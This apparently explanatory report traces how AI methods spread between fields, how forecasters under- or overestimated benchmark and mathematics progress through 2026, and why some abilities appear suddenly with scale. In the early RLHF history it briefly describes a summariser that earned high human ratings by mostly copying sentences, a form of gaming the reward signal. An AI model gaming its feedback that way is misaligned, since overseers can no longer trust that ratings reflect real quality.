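Some goals are easy to recognise but hard to write down as a formula. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, had people watch pairs of short clips of a game or a simulated robot and choose the better one. A second network, the reward model, learned to give each clip a score that predicted these choices:

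P(person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

If the reward model scores A one point higher than B, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is about 73%. The system then trained to get high scores from the reward model. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip with about 900 comparisons.

In September 2019, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to a language model in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. The model learned to continue stories in a requested tone from only 5,000 comparisons, but when trained on 60,000 comparisons to summarise articles, it mostly copied whole sentences. People rated the copies highly, possibly because copied sentences are easy to check and rarely false.

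A year later, an overlapping team improved the quality of the human judgements and used larger models. In *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020), people preferred a model's summaries of online posts to those the posters had written. In March 2022, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues extended the method to general requests in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*. People preferred answers from their model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Eight months later, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which used similar training.

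From 2019, a map of papers would have linked learning from human preferences with language models. But someone who judged the method by the summariser that copied sentences could easily have expected little from it.

### Language models: from text to robot control

Researchers had tried for decades to make robots follow spoken or written instructions. Large language models added general knowledge, such as that a sponge can clean up a spill. In January 2022, Huang, Abbeel and colleagues asked language models to plan household tasks in a simulated home (*Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*). Many plans sounded sensible but used actions that the simulator didn't have. Only about 18% of one model's plans could run. Matching each step to the nearest available action raised this to about 79%, but the altered plans were less often correct.

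Three months later, Google researchers used a language model with a real robot in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (2022). The language model estimated how useful each of the robot's skills would be for the request, a separate network estimated how likely each skill was to succeed in the current situation, and the robot chose the skill with the highest product. If "pick up the sponge" has a usefulness of 0.6 and a 0.1 chance of success, while "find a sponge" has 0.3 and 0.9, the products are 0.06 and 0.27, so the robot chooses to find a sponge. With Google's PaLM model, the robot chose a correct sequence of skills for 84% of 101 instructions and carried out 74%. Replacing an earlier language model with PaLM roughly halved the errors, which is unusually direct evidence of a spillover because the researchers improved the language model and measured the effect on the robot.

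The robot could still only use skills that it had learned separately. *RT-2* (2023), also from Google, represented the robot's movements as text, so that one model could learn from web pages, pictures and robot recordings together. In unfamiliar situations, it succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 32% for its predecessor. Learning from the web made the robot better at deciding when to use the physical movements it had practised, but did not teach it new ones.

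In October 2024, the company Physical Intelligence combined a model trained on text and pictures with a close relative of diffusion in π0, a robot system that could fold laundry. A map of transfers between pairs of areas would show language models and diffusion reaching robotics separately, but not that π0 combined them.

### Crossings that disappointed

All of these crossings succeeded. Researchers seldom publish failures, but there are a few useful exceptions.

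*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes an attempt to improve a language model's reasoning with the tree search that had helped DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human Go players. Tree search explores possible moves and their consequences, using a value network to choose which branches to explore further. DeepSeek split answers into steps and searched among them, but a language model has far more options than a game player. A chess position has roughly 35 legal moves, so three moves can unfold in about 43,000 ways. With 100,000 possible pieces of text at each step, three steps can unfold in 10^15 ways. DeepSeek therefore limited the search, which sometimes left the model stuck on mediocre solutions. It also had trouble training a value network to evaluate unfinished reasoning. Search could help a trained model answer questions, but the model did not keep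 improving by learning from its own searches, as AlphaGo had. DeepSeek succeeded instead with reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

The researchers add that their failure does not prove the approach can't work. Google DeepMind had already combined language models with tree search in AlphaProof, which solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof wrote its proofs in a formal language, so a computer could check every step. A concept network would link tree search to language models in the same way for both projects, and would not show that a reliable checker made such a difference.

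Dosovitskiy and colleagues got disappointing results when they applied a language-training method to pictures. They hid parts of pictures and trained a transformer to fill them in, as BERT had done with words. This raised accuracy to 79.9%, 2 percentage points better than training from scratch but still 4 points behind initial training on labelled pictures. About a year later, in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (2021), He, Chen and colleagues reached 87.8% with the same idea, partly by hiding three-quarters of each picture.

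Diffusion models were harder to apply to text than to images. Gulrajani and Hashimoto (2023), in *Likelihood-Based Diffusion Language Models*, estimated that theirs needed about 64 times as much computing power as a conventional language model to reach the same quality. Later versions came much closer. It is therefore risky to conclude that a method has failed to transfer, since the improvement it needs may come a year or two later. But a warning that it could transfer eventually isn't much use without a time frame.

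### Gains that grow with scale

The Vision Transformer's dependence on data may be part of a wider pattern in which the transformer's advantage grows with scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured how much more computing power LSTMs, the leading type of language model before 2017, need to match the quality of transformers. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much as a modern transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the trend to the amounts of computing power used for training in 2023 gave a 352-fold advantage for the switch from LSTMs to early transformers.

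This can happen when added computing power reduces errors faster under the new method. Suppose the reducible part of the error shrinks in proportion to C^(−a) for the old method and C^(−b) for the new one, where C is computing power and b is larger than a. The new method's advantage grows in proportion to C^(1 − a/b). If a is 0.08 and b is 0.10, the exponent is 0.2, so 100,000 times as much computing power multiplies the advantage by 10. A method that is half as efficient as its rival in a small test would be five times as efficient at the larger scale. Gundlach and colleagues raise this possibility and warn that limited computing power can keep researchers from discovering an advance as well as from using it.

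Most improvements did not follow this pattern. Gundlach and colleagues tested changes made to transformers since 2017, such as different ways of encoding word order, and found that they helped by about the same factor at every scale, usually less than 2. They estimate that the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and data account for 88% of the progress they could reconstruct up to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale. A network based on paper or citation counts would not obviously distinguish these two changes from the many small improvements.

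The figure of 352 is a long extrapolation, because Gundlach and colleagues trained models with at most 29 million parameters, and they note that better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap. By contrast, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) found from historical data that changes in how fast models improve with scale had contributed almost nothing. But newer methods and larger budgets arrived together, so their effects are hard to separate in such data. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the bias towards large scales as established, and also considers an extreme case in which better algorithms add nothing until there is enough computing power to use them. The experiments on small models don't establish the bias that firmly, but together with the Vision Transformer results they are good reason to distrust conclusions drawn from a single small test.

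### Citations between areas

Citation studies show fewer connections between areas of AI than these histories might suggest. In *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied 106,622 papers from leading conferences between 2000 and 2024. They divided the field into computer vision, language processing, machine learning, web search and general AI, then compared the citations between each pair with the number expected from how many papers each area had. If vision had 20% of the papers and machine learning 30%, 6% of all citations would be expected to go from vision to machine learning.

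Over the whole period, vision papers cited machine learning 1.1 times as often as expected, the only case in which one subfield cited another more often than expected. Vision papers cited other vision papers 5.3 times as often as expected. Machine learning papers cited each of the other subfields at most 0.3 times as often as expected. Citations to machine learning rose over time, from 0.8 to 1.3 times the expected number in vision papers and from 0.6 to 1.1 times in language processing papers.

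The categories obscure part of the transformer's history. *Attention Is All You Need* is about translation but appeared at a machine-learning conference, so when a vision paper cites it, the map shows a link to machine learning and none to language processing. Citations also accumulate slowly. In the data of Li and colleagues, papers that collected at least 25 citations took an average of about 1,150 days to reach that number in the early years and about 700 days in more recent ones. Diffusion models went from a first attempt at protein structures to laboratory success in about 200 days.

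*A Dynamical Cartography of the Epistemic Diffusion of Artificial Intelligence in Neuroscience* (Fontaine, 2025) found even less movement within a single science. It mapped 855,691 neuroscience papers from 1970 to 2020, of which 26,374 mentioned AI, and grouped them into nine areas by vocabulary. AI papers appeared in every area, but most of their citations came from the same area, and since the 1990s they have generally spread less widely than other papers. Fontaine concludes that AI tools made for one area seldom transfer to another.

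That conclusion may be too strong, because the data include only neuroscience journals and no conference papers. If epilepsy researchers and vision researchers both take a method directly from a machine-learning conference, they need not cite each other, and the map would then show no circulation between them. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a method that works in one part of a science will soon spread to the rest.

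### The path, the date and the size

The table gives approximate dates for the six crossings. When a gain became clear is partly a matter of opinion. The last row counts from the release of GPT-3.

| Crossing | Method published | Early attempt in the new area | Gain plain | Months from attempt to gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers to images | June 2017 | February 2018 | October 2020 | 32 |
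| Transformers to protein structure | June 2017 | April 2019 | November 2020 | 19 |
| Diffusion to protein design | March 2015 | May 2022 | December 2022 | 7 |
| Diffusion to robot control | March 2015 | May 2022 | March 2023 | 10 |
| Human preferences to language assistants | June 2017 | September 2019 | March 2022 | 30 |
| Language models to robot control | May 2020 | January 2022 | July 2023 | 18 |

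A detailed concept network could have shown each path by the date of the early attempt. Authorship might have revealed some paths sooner, since the same people often took a method from one area to another. The early attempt is a better signal than a possible link because it shows that someone thought the combination was worth trying.

The dates are much harder to predict. The wait before the early attempt ranged from 8 months to more than 7 years. A forecaster who always predicted success 18 months after an attempt would have been wrong by about a year in three of the six cases. Any date predicted for an attempt that never succeeds would be wrong, and nobody knows how many such attempts there are.

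The size of the gain was even harder to predict, because early results were often poor. The first image transformer reduced error by less than 2%, the first summariser copied its sentences, and most of the first household plans could not be carried out. A network would have recorded these attempts the same way as hundreds of others that failed. Testing a method at several scales would have been more informative, but the most convincing test of the Vision Transformer needed 303 million images that only Google had.

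## Which AI capability gains surprised forecasters, and by how much?

The largest surprises on record have been in mathematics. Forecasters badly underestimated AI's progress on school competition problems in 2022, and later underestimated how soon AI would solve famous open problems. Between those two misses, a group whose members mostly expected fast progress predicted several benchmark scores quite accurately. Of the thirteen predictions compared below, only one clearly fits a spillover account, in which an advance in one area produces an unexpected gain in another. However, the companies have not disclosed what caused several of the biggest gains.

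### Forecasts from 2021 and 2022

In August 2021, the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt opened a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accurate probabilities. Forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June 2022. One was MATH, a set of competition problems for strong secondary-school students. The best system in 2021 solved 6.9% of them, and the forecasters expected 12.7%. The score actually reached 50.3%, a rise more than seven times as large as they predicted. According to the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, they had considered a score above 20% extremely unlikely.

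Google published the 50.3% result on the last day that counted for the forecast, so a delay of one day would have made it look much better. But the result also came earlier than Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, expected. In a separate forecast, the group gave only about a one-in-four chance of a score above 50.3% by 2026.

The score came from Google's Minerva, which combined several recent advances. Google started with PaLM, its large general language model, which scored 8.8%. Further training on scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics raised this to 33.6%. Having the model attempt each problem many times and give its most common answer raised it to 50.3%. The size of the general model also mattered, since a much smaller version with the same mathematical training scored only 14.1% without the repeated attempts.

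This is a fairly clear spillover from general language modelling to mathematics. However, the papers on PaLM, the voting method and having large models write out their reasoning came out between January and April 2022, months after the forecasts, so a spillover network could have given a few months' warning at most.

On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, the forecasters expected the best score to rise from 44% to 57.1%, but it rose to 68%. That gain came from Chinchilla, a standard transformer that DeepMind had trained on far more text than was usual for its size. The forecasters did better on the other two benchmarks. Progress was somewhat faster than they expected at recognising actions in videos, and somewhat slower at recognising images altered to fool the system.

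Extrapolating a trend would not have improved the MATH forecast, because the benchmark's creators had found that accuracy rose very slowly with model size. The history of other benchmarks might have helped more. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a system can predict the last word of a passage, the best score rose from 7% to 49% within a year. Forecasters also learned from the experience. In mid-2022, Steinhardt made new forecasts for July 2023, and the results fell at the 41st percentile of the forecast range for MATH and the 66th for MMLU, both close to the middle.

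Other forecasters went on underestimating progress on these benchmarks. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people made predictions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. Some were experts in these subjects and others were "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI systems went on to achieve:

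| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts were wrong about the olympiad but only mildly surprised by the benchmarks. Superforecasters gave three of the four outcomes in the table less than a 10% chance. The four outcomes were not independent, because better language models raise scores on all these tests, so it is more reasonable to count them as one or two surprises than as four. If they had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening, and the experts' figures about 1 in 500.

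Forecasters in the tournament overestimated progress in some other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram by 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually removed. This makes it less likely that they underestimated AI progress because of a general reluctance to predict change.

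The same forecasters may have underestimated progress partly because they underestimated spending. They thought that the most expensive AI training run in 2030 would cost about $100–180 million. Less than a year later OpenAI released GPT-4, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, said had cost more than $100 million to train. Forecasters who underestimate spending will underestimate progress even if they know exactly how capability depends on scale.

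The tournament also offers some support for simple extrapolation. Across the 38 questions with known answers, individual forecasters did no better than a rule that continued the trend, or even one that assumed no change. But the institute explains that many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. These rules would do well on such questions whether or not they could predict AI progress.

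### A survey that came close

The website AI Digest asked 421 people to predict the best scores AI would have reached on five benchmarks by the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared the median answers with the outcomes. On RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning problems on which a score of 1 matches a human expert baseline, the median forecast was 1.1 and the best score was 1.13. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems with checkable answers, the median forecast was 40% and the best score was 40.7%.

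The FrontierMath result is less impressive than it looks. The survey first gave 2% as the best score to date, but OpenAI's o3 model had already raised it to 24%, and the organisers updated the figure only several weeks after the survey opened. Respondents who knew about o3 had to predict a rise of 16 percentage points rather than 38. Because the jump from 2% to 24% happened before the survey opened, the survey can't test whether anyone had expected it. The RE-Bench score comes from one model on five of the seven problems, and other leading models might have scored higher.

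The respondents did less well on Cybench, a set of tasks from professional cybersecurity competitions. They predicted a rise from 35% to 62%, but the best score reached 82%. Epoch AI read explanations from a few dozen respondents. Some had relied on a general sense that the tasks were hard instead of extending the existing trend. Others thought companies would avoid reporting high scores for fear of scrutiny. A map of research fields would not have corrected either mistake.

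The survey suggests that extending a trend works well for a benchmark on which scores are already rising. But trends can steepen. Respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined yearly revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Many had extrapolated growth of two or three times a year, partly from an outdated starting figure. Tripling the right figure would still have given only $19.2 billion, whereas revenue grew almost fivefold.

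The accuracy of the benchmark forecasts may depend on who made them. AI Digest recruited respondents mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. Nearly three-quarters said they had professional or academic experience with AI, most of them five years or less. Half of all respondents expected machines to outperform humans at every task, at lower cost, by 2030. Forecasters who always expect fast progress might do well in any year when progress is fast. But respondents who expected human-level machines later did about as well as the rest.

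Epoch AI's comparison also uses median forecasts, which don't show how confident forecasters were. Someone who predicted 62% on Cybench but thought 82% was quite possible would not have been surprised by a score of 82%. The 20-point miss is therefore weaker evidence of surprise than the MATH result, which the Hypermind forecasters had nearly ruled out.

Respondents did assign probabilities to changes in OpenAI's risk ratings. The median respondent gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high, and OpenAI did raise it. Many had doubted that a model could give meaningful help to people without expert training. Events with a 30% chance should happen fairly often, so this is a mild surprise at most.

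### Forecasts that events soon overtook

A panel with more senior members has tended to expect slower progress. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP, a panel that includes 339 experts from universities, companies and policy organisations who regularly answer questions about AI. LEAP also includes superforecasters and members of the public.

In late 2025, the median expert in a Forecasting Research Institute survey predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of very hard programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI*. Progress therefore seems to be about five years ahead of the forecast, but the test had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved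 five. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the four best earlier models had each solved one problem, and that together they had solved three different ones. With so few problems, five correct answers are compatible with a true success rate from about 12% to 62%. The experts probably underestimated progress, but the test is too small to show by how much.

The panel's forecast of METR's time horizon looked too low even sooner. METR, an independent evaluator, estimates the length of the software tasks that AI systems can complete 80% of the time, measured in hours of work by a human expert. The best figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that on 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR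 published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Progress would have had to almost stop for more than seven months for the median forecast to be right.

### Open problems in mathematics

The Millennium Prize Problems are seven math problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute selected in 2000, offering $1 million for each solution. By 2025, mathematicians had solved one. In August and September of that year, LEAP asked experts how likely AI was to solve another or substantially help solve it. The median expert's answers were 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by the end of 2030 and 60% by the end of 2040 (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025).

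On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is to determine whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, for example by producing infinite speeds. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that 10,000 AI agents running on an unreleased model found such a breakdown, known as a "blow-up". The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math's 'Millennium Problems'* (2026) reports that the work took 88 hours. OpenAI checked the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, with the help of internal Claude models.

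The panel's figures were low partly because of the question's resolution criteria. The question resolves "yes" only if the Clay institute reports a solution, and the institute's rules require at least two years to pass after publication. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explained that he therefore gave only a 2% chance for 2027, but 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040.

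Under this rule, Clay could recognise a solution by the end of 2030 only if it was published by the end of 2028, just over three years after the survey. If the chance was the same each year, a 20% probability over that period implies roughly 6% to 7% for the first year. Forecasters who overlooked the rule and gave 10% by the end of 2027 were implying less than 5% for the first year. Either way, the median expert gave roughly a one in 20 chance to what happened. A quarter of the experts gave at least 50% for 2030, which implies a first-year chance of at least about one in five.

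A smaller forecast supports the same conclusion. In Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), 17 forecasters predicted when an AI system working independently would solve such a problem and have the proof published in a peer-reviewed journal. Their median answer was December 2035.

In January 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said publicly that the company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving a Millennium problem and might do so within a year or 18 months. Later reports identified the problem as Navier–Stokes. Hassabis was right about the problem and only a few months off on the date, though a different company solved it first. LEAP reports that people who gave high probabilities often cited his statement, and Mayland called it the biggest influence on the forecast. Those who gave low probabilities pointed out that only one Millennium problem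 had been solved in 25 years, or doubted that language models could develop new concepts. One expert quoted the Clay institute's president, who said in June 2025 that AI was very far from saying anything serious about these problems.

According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, by July 2026 AI systems had made significant contributions to research mathematics without human help, including one on the unit distance problem. On 1 August, OpenAI published solutions to ten problems whose main results had seen no progress for at least a decade. A forecaster who updated monthly on such evidence would have been much less surprised in September than LEAP's experts had reason to be.

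### Where the mathematical gains came from

The Navier–Stokes proof drew on human ideas. Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* explains that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed a method called forcing. It uses a term that most experts had considered unimportant, which represents an outside force in the official version of the problem. Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge pursued the method for about a year with Anthropic's models, and in August 2026 they used it to prove a blow-up in the simpler Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI turned to forcing after hearing of this work, but OpenAI denies having seen the work. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof of a Navier–Stokes blow-up that needs no outside force.

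Forcing explains why the problem was within reach, but not why AI systems in 2026 could do the work when those of 2025 apparently could not. A spillover account of the AI capability would have to explain this difference, and OpenAI has not published enough about its model for outsiders to do so.

Ideas also moved between distant areas of mathematics in the results that OpenAI released on 6 October. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count 722 papers on 372 open problems. One proves that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how primes are spaced, has no zeros in a large region where mathematicians had been unable to rule them out. That paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recalls bringing a construction into geometry from ergodic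 theory, which studies the long-run behaviour of changing systems. Sauer then found the same trick in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart".

These are good examples of recombination, and they suggest that a concept network of mathematics might help predict which problems AI systems will solve next. But the construction was available to mathematicians before October, and the change was in the AI systems' ability to use it.

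*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The earlier record was four in a whole year, a rate of two per six months. The cause of this increase is harder to establish than its size.

Ranking problems by mentions gives little weight to obscure ones that nobody had tried hard to solve, which can distort simpler counts. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes a website listing problems posed by Paul Erdős, where 111 changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025. Mathematicians had already solved some of those years earlier. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), written in August, uses lists of problems that existed beforehand and calls acceleration in mathematics likely but hard to measure. Results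 since then have made the acceleration much harder to doubt.

The AI systems also did not mainly search for counterexamples, which might have been a narrower skill. Leech and colleagues found that counterexamples made up 21% of OpenAI's October results. djbinder found that they made up about a fifth of AI results on the 300 most-discussed problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

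### Thirteen predictions compared

The table includes every benchmark from the 2021 contest and the AI Digest survey, plus the more notable predictions from other sources. Forecasts are medians or the contest's combined estimates unless marked otherwise. "Known trend" means that scores were already rising and there is no public evidence of a special cause.

| Capability and date | Forecast | Outcome | Size of miss | Source of gain |
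|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | 38 points too low | Transfer from general language models |
| MMLU, June 2022 | 57.1% | 68% | 11 points too low | Known trend, faster |
| Actions in videos, June 2022 | 73.0% | Somewhat higher | Small | Known trend, faster |
| Altered images, June 2022 | 70.4% | Somewhat lower | Small | Known trend, slower |
| Olympiad gold, July 2025 | 8.6% chance (experts), 2.3% (superforecasters) | Achieved | Large | Not public |
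| RE-Bench, end of 2025 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.03 too low | Known trend |
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | 0.7 points too low | Known trend |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs), end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | 7 points too high | Known trend, slower |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks), end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% | 13 points too low | Known trend, faster |
| Cybench, end of 2025 | 62% | 82% | 20 points too low | Known trend, faster |
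| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | 14% | At least 33% | At least 19 points too low | Not public |
| AI help on a Millennium problem | 20% chance by 2030, 60% by 2040 | Proof in September 2026 | About a decade early | Not public |
| Top 100 open problems, six months of 2026 | About 2 at the earlier record pace | 32 | 16 times the record pace | Not public |

(The figure of a decade assumes that the panel's probability rose steadily between 2030 and 2040, and allows two years for Clay's rule.)

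Only the MATH result clearly fits the spillover account. Existing trends are enough to explain eight of the other entries, although training on general programming may have contributed to the Cybench score. The remaining four, which include most of the largest misses, have no publicly known cause. At the olympiad, for example, OpenAI and Google used general language models that reasoned in ordinary language, whereas AlphaProof had needed a formal language the year before. The improvement could have come from transfer from other kinds of reasoning or from more training on mathematics, and neither company published enough to tell which. The number of spillovers could therefore range from one to five or more. Separately, some jumps in scores may be artefacts of how a benchmark awards points.

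Someone who remembered only the six largest misses (MATH, the olympiad, Cybench, LiveCodeBench Pro and the two entries on open problems) would overlook every prediction that was accurate or too high. The apparent share of spillovers would also rise from one in 13 to one in six. The table has some of this bias too, because its last three entries are there partly for their dramatic outcomes.

Longer records include many easily forgotten cases where AI progress was slower than forecast. Planned Obsolescence describes a 2016 survey in which experts predicted dates for a range of AI milestones. Progress in language was faster than they expected, but progress in robotics and game-playing was slower. When the researchers repeated the survey in mid-2022, the experts thought AI systems were years away from writing a good school history essay, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do this within months.

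Companies' announcements are selective in a similar way. When OpenAI released its ten results in August 2026, Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, noted that the company had not said how many problems its model had failed to solve. The October release was more informative, since Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems and got results on 372, or roughly 9%.

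Forecasting records also leave out capabilities that nobody thought to ask about. Every entry in the table is there because someone thought the capability worth a question or the problem worth solving, so the table would probably miss an advance from a wholly unexpected direction. This gap matters more for spillovers than for trends, because a trend starts with a benchmark people already watch.

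## Why do some capabilities appear suddenly as models improve?

Some sudden gains result from all-or-nothing scoring, and others seem to come from abrupt changes inside the model. Both can surprise people because a task that needs many things to go right usually fails until nearly all of them do. In small models, researchers have forecast the timing of one such jump by tracking an internal change that precedes it. Nobody has yet shown that this works for the much larger models behind the most surprising gains.

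### The dispute over emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They collected dozens of examples in which models performed no better than chance up to a certain size and much better beyond it. On MMLU, for instance, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer scored no better than chance, while some with 70 to 280 billion did far better. They concluded that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extrapolating from smaller models.

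Capabilities that appear suddenly can mislead experts. In the Word in Context test, a system has to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than guessing even with 175 billion parameters, and its developers suggested that its design or training objective might be the cause. PaLM later succeeded with 540 billion parameters and no major change of design. A forecaster who trusted the developers' explanation would have expected progress to require a new design or training objective, when a larger model was enough.

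Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that much of the suddenness came from how researchers scored the tests. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, they found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring methods. One gives credit only if the whole answer is exactly right, and the other only if the model ranks the correct option first. Under either method, a model can improve a great deal while its score stays at zero.

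The arithmetic is simple. If a task has L steps, and a model gets each one right independently with probability p, it completes the task with probability p^L. For ten steps:

| Success on each step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Improving from 50% to 80% on each step raises success on the whole task by only 11 percentage points, while improving from 80% to 99% adds another 79. Small tests can make this jump look even more sudden. With 100 such tasks, a model that gets each step right half the time has about a 90% chance of completing none, so it looks as if it has no ability at all.

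Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on arithmetic by GPT-3 and related models. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the jumps turned into smooth curves. When they kept the strict scoring but added many more problems, even the smallest models did better than chance. They also produced artificial jumps in image-recognition models by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

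The same reasoning may explain a well-known jump in three-digit addition. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) reports accuracy of 1% with 6 billion parameters, 8% with 13 billion and 80% with 175 billion. If the answers have three digits and the model gets each digit right independently, those figures correspond to 22%, 43% and 93% accuracy per digit, a much less dramatic rise. The last two models also differ 13-fold in size, and without results for sizes in between, we can't tell how gradual the rise was.

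Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that this explanation has limits. They say that some claimed abilities are mirages, but they do not rule out that models can gain an ability abruptly. A score that improves smoothly can also be misleading. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of adding 10 and 11. Counting correct digits treats the answers 22 and 11 as equally good because each has one wrong digit, although one is off by 1 and the other by 10. Wei and colleagues had already found that models too small to score above chance were assigning gradually higher probabilities to the right answers, but they noted that this did not help predict when scores would rise sharply.

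### Smooth causes and practical jumps

A jump that comes from all-or-nothing scoring can still matter, because real tasks are often all-or-nothing too. A program with one fatal error doesn't run, and an intruder who gets through nine of a network's ten defences may still gain nothing. If a model's reliability against each of the ten defences rises from 90% to 99%, its attacks succeed 90% of the time instead of 35%. Schaeffer and colleagues' argument is useful to the network's defenders because it implies that someone who measured the individual steps could have anticipated this jump.

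Real steps are not independent, however, and a model may be able to correct its mistakes. Suppose a model succeeds at each step 80% of the time, then learns to notice every failure and try again once. Its success rate rises to 96% on each step and from 11% to 66% on the ten-step task. Its first attempts are no better than before, so a forecaster who tracked only those would have missed the improvement.

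A jump can also come from a change in how people use a model. Bengio and colleagues note that models became sharply better at adding large numbers once users prompted them to work step by step. But this kind of prompting may need a large model. Wei and colleagues report that it helped on mathematical word problems only in models with roughly 100 billion parameters or more, so a small-scale test would have been misleading, as with image transformers.

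### Tasks that need several skills

A model may also learn the skills a task requires at different times during training. In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) trained diffusion models to draw objects of a requested shape, colour and size, but left some combinations out of the training pictures. The models first learned to draw missing combinations that differed from the training pictures in one property. Later, and quite suddenly, they learned to draw small blue triangles, which differed in two. They had learned shape and size early, but colour held them back. Progress looked smooth when the researchers averaged the scores for the three properties, but sudden when they multiplied them.

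They describe this with a simple formula. Suppose a model has a probability p of learning each skill at each training step and never forgets one. The probability that it has all n of the skills it needs after t steps is

P = (1 − (1 − p)^t)^n

If p is 1%, the approximate number of steps needed to reach different values of P is:

| Skills needed | P = 10% | P = 50% | P = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 70 | 230 |
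| 10 | 160 | 270 | 450 |
| 100 | 380 | 500 | 680 |

The rise from 10% to 90% takes 220 steps for one skill and about 300 for 10 or 100 skills. The wait before the rise changes more with the number of skills. Researchers usually plot training on a logarithmic scale, which makes an ordinary rise after a long wait look like a jump.

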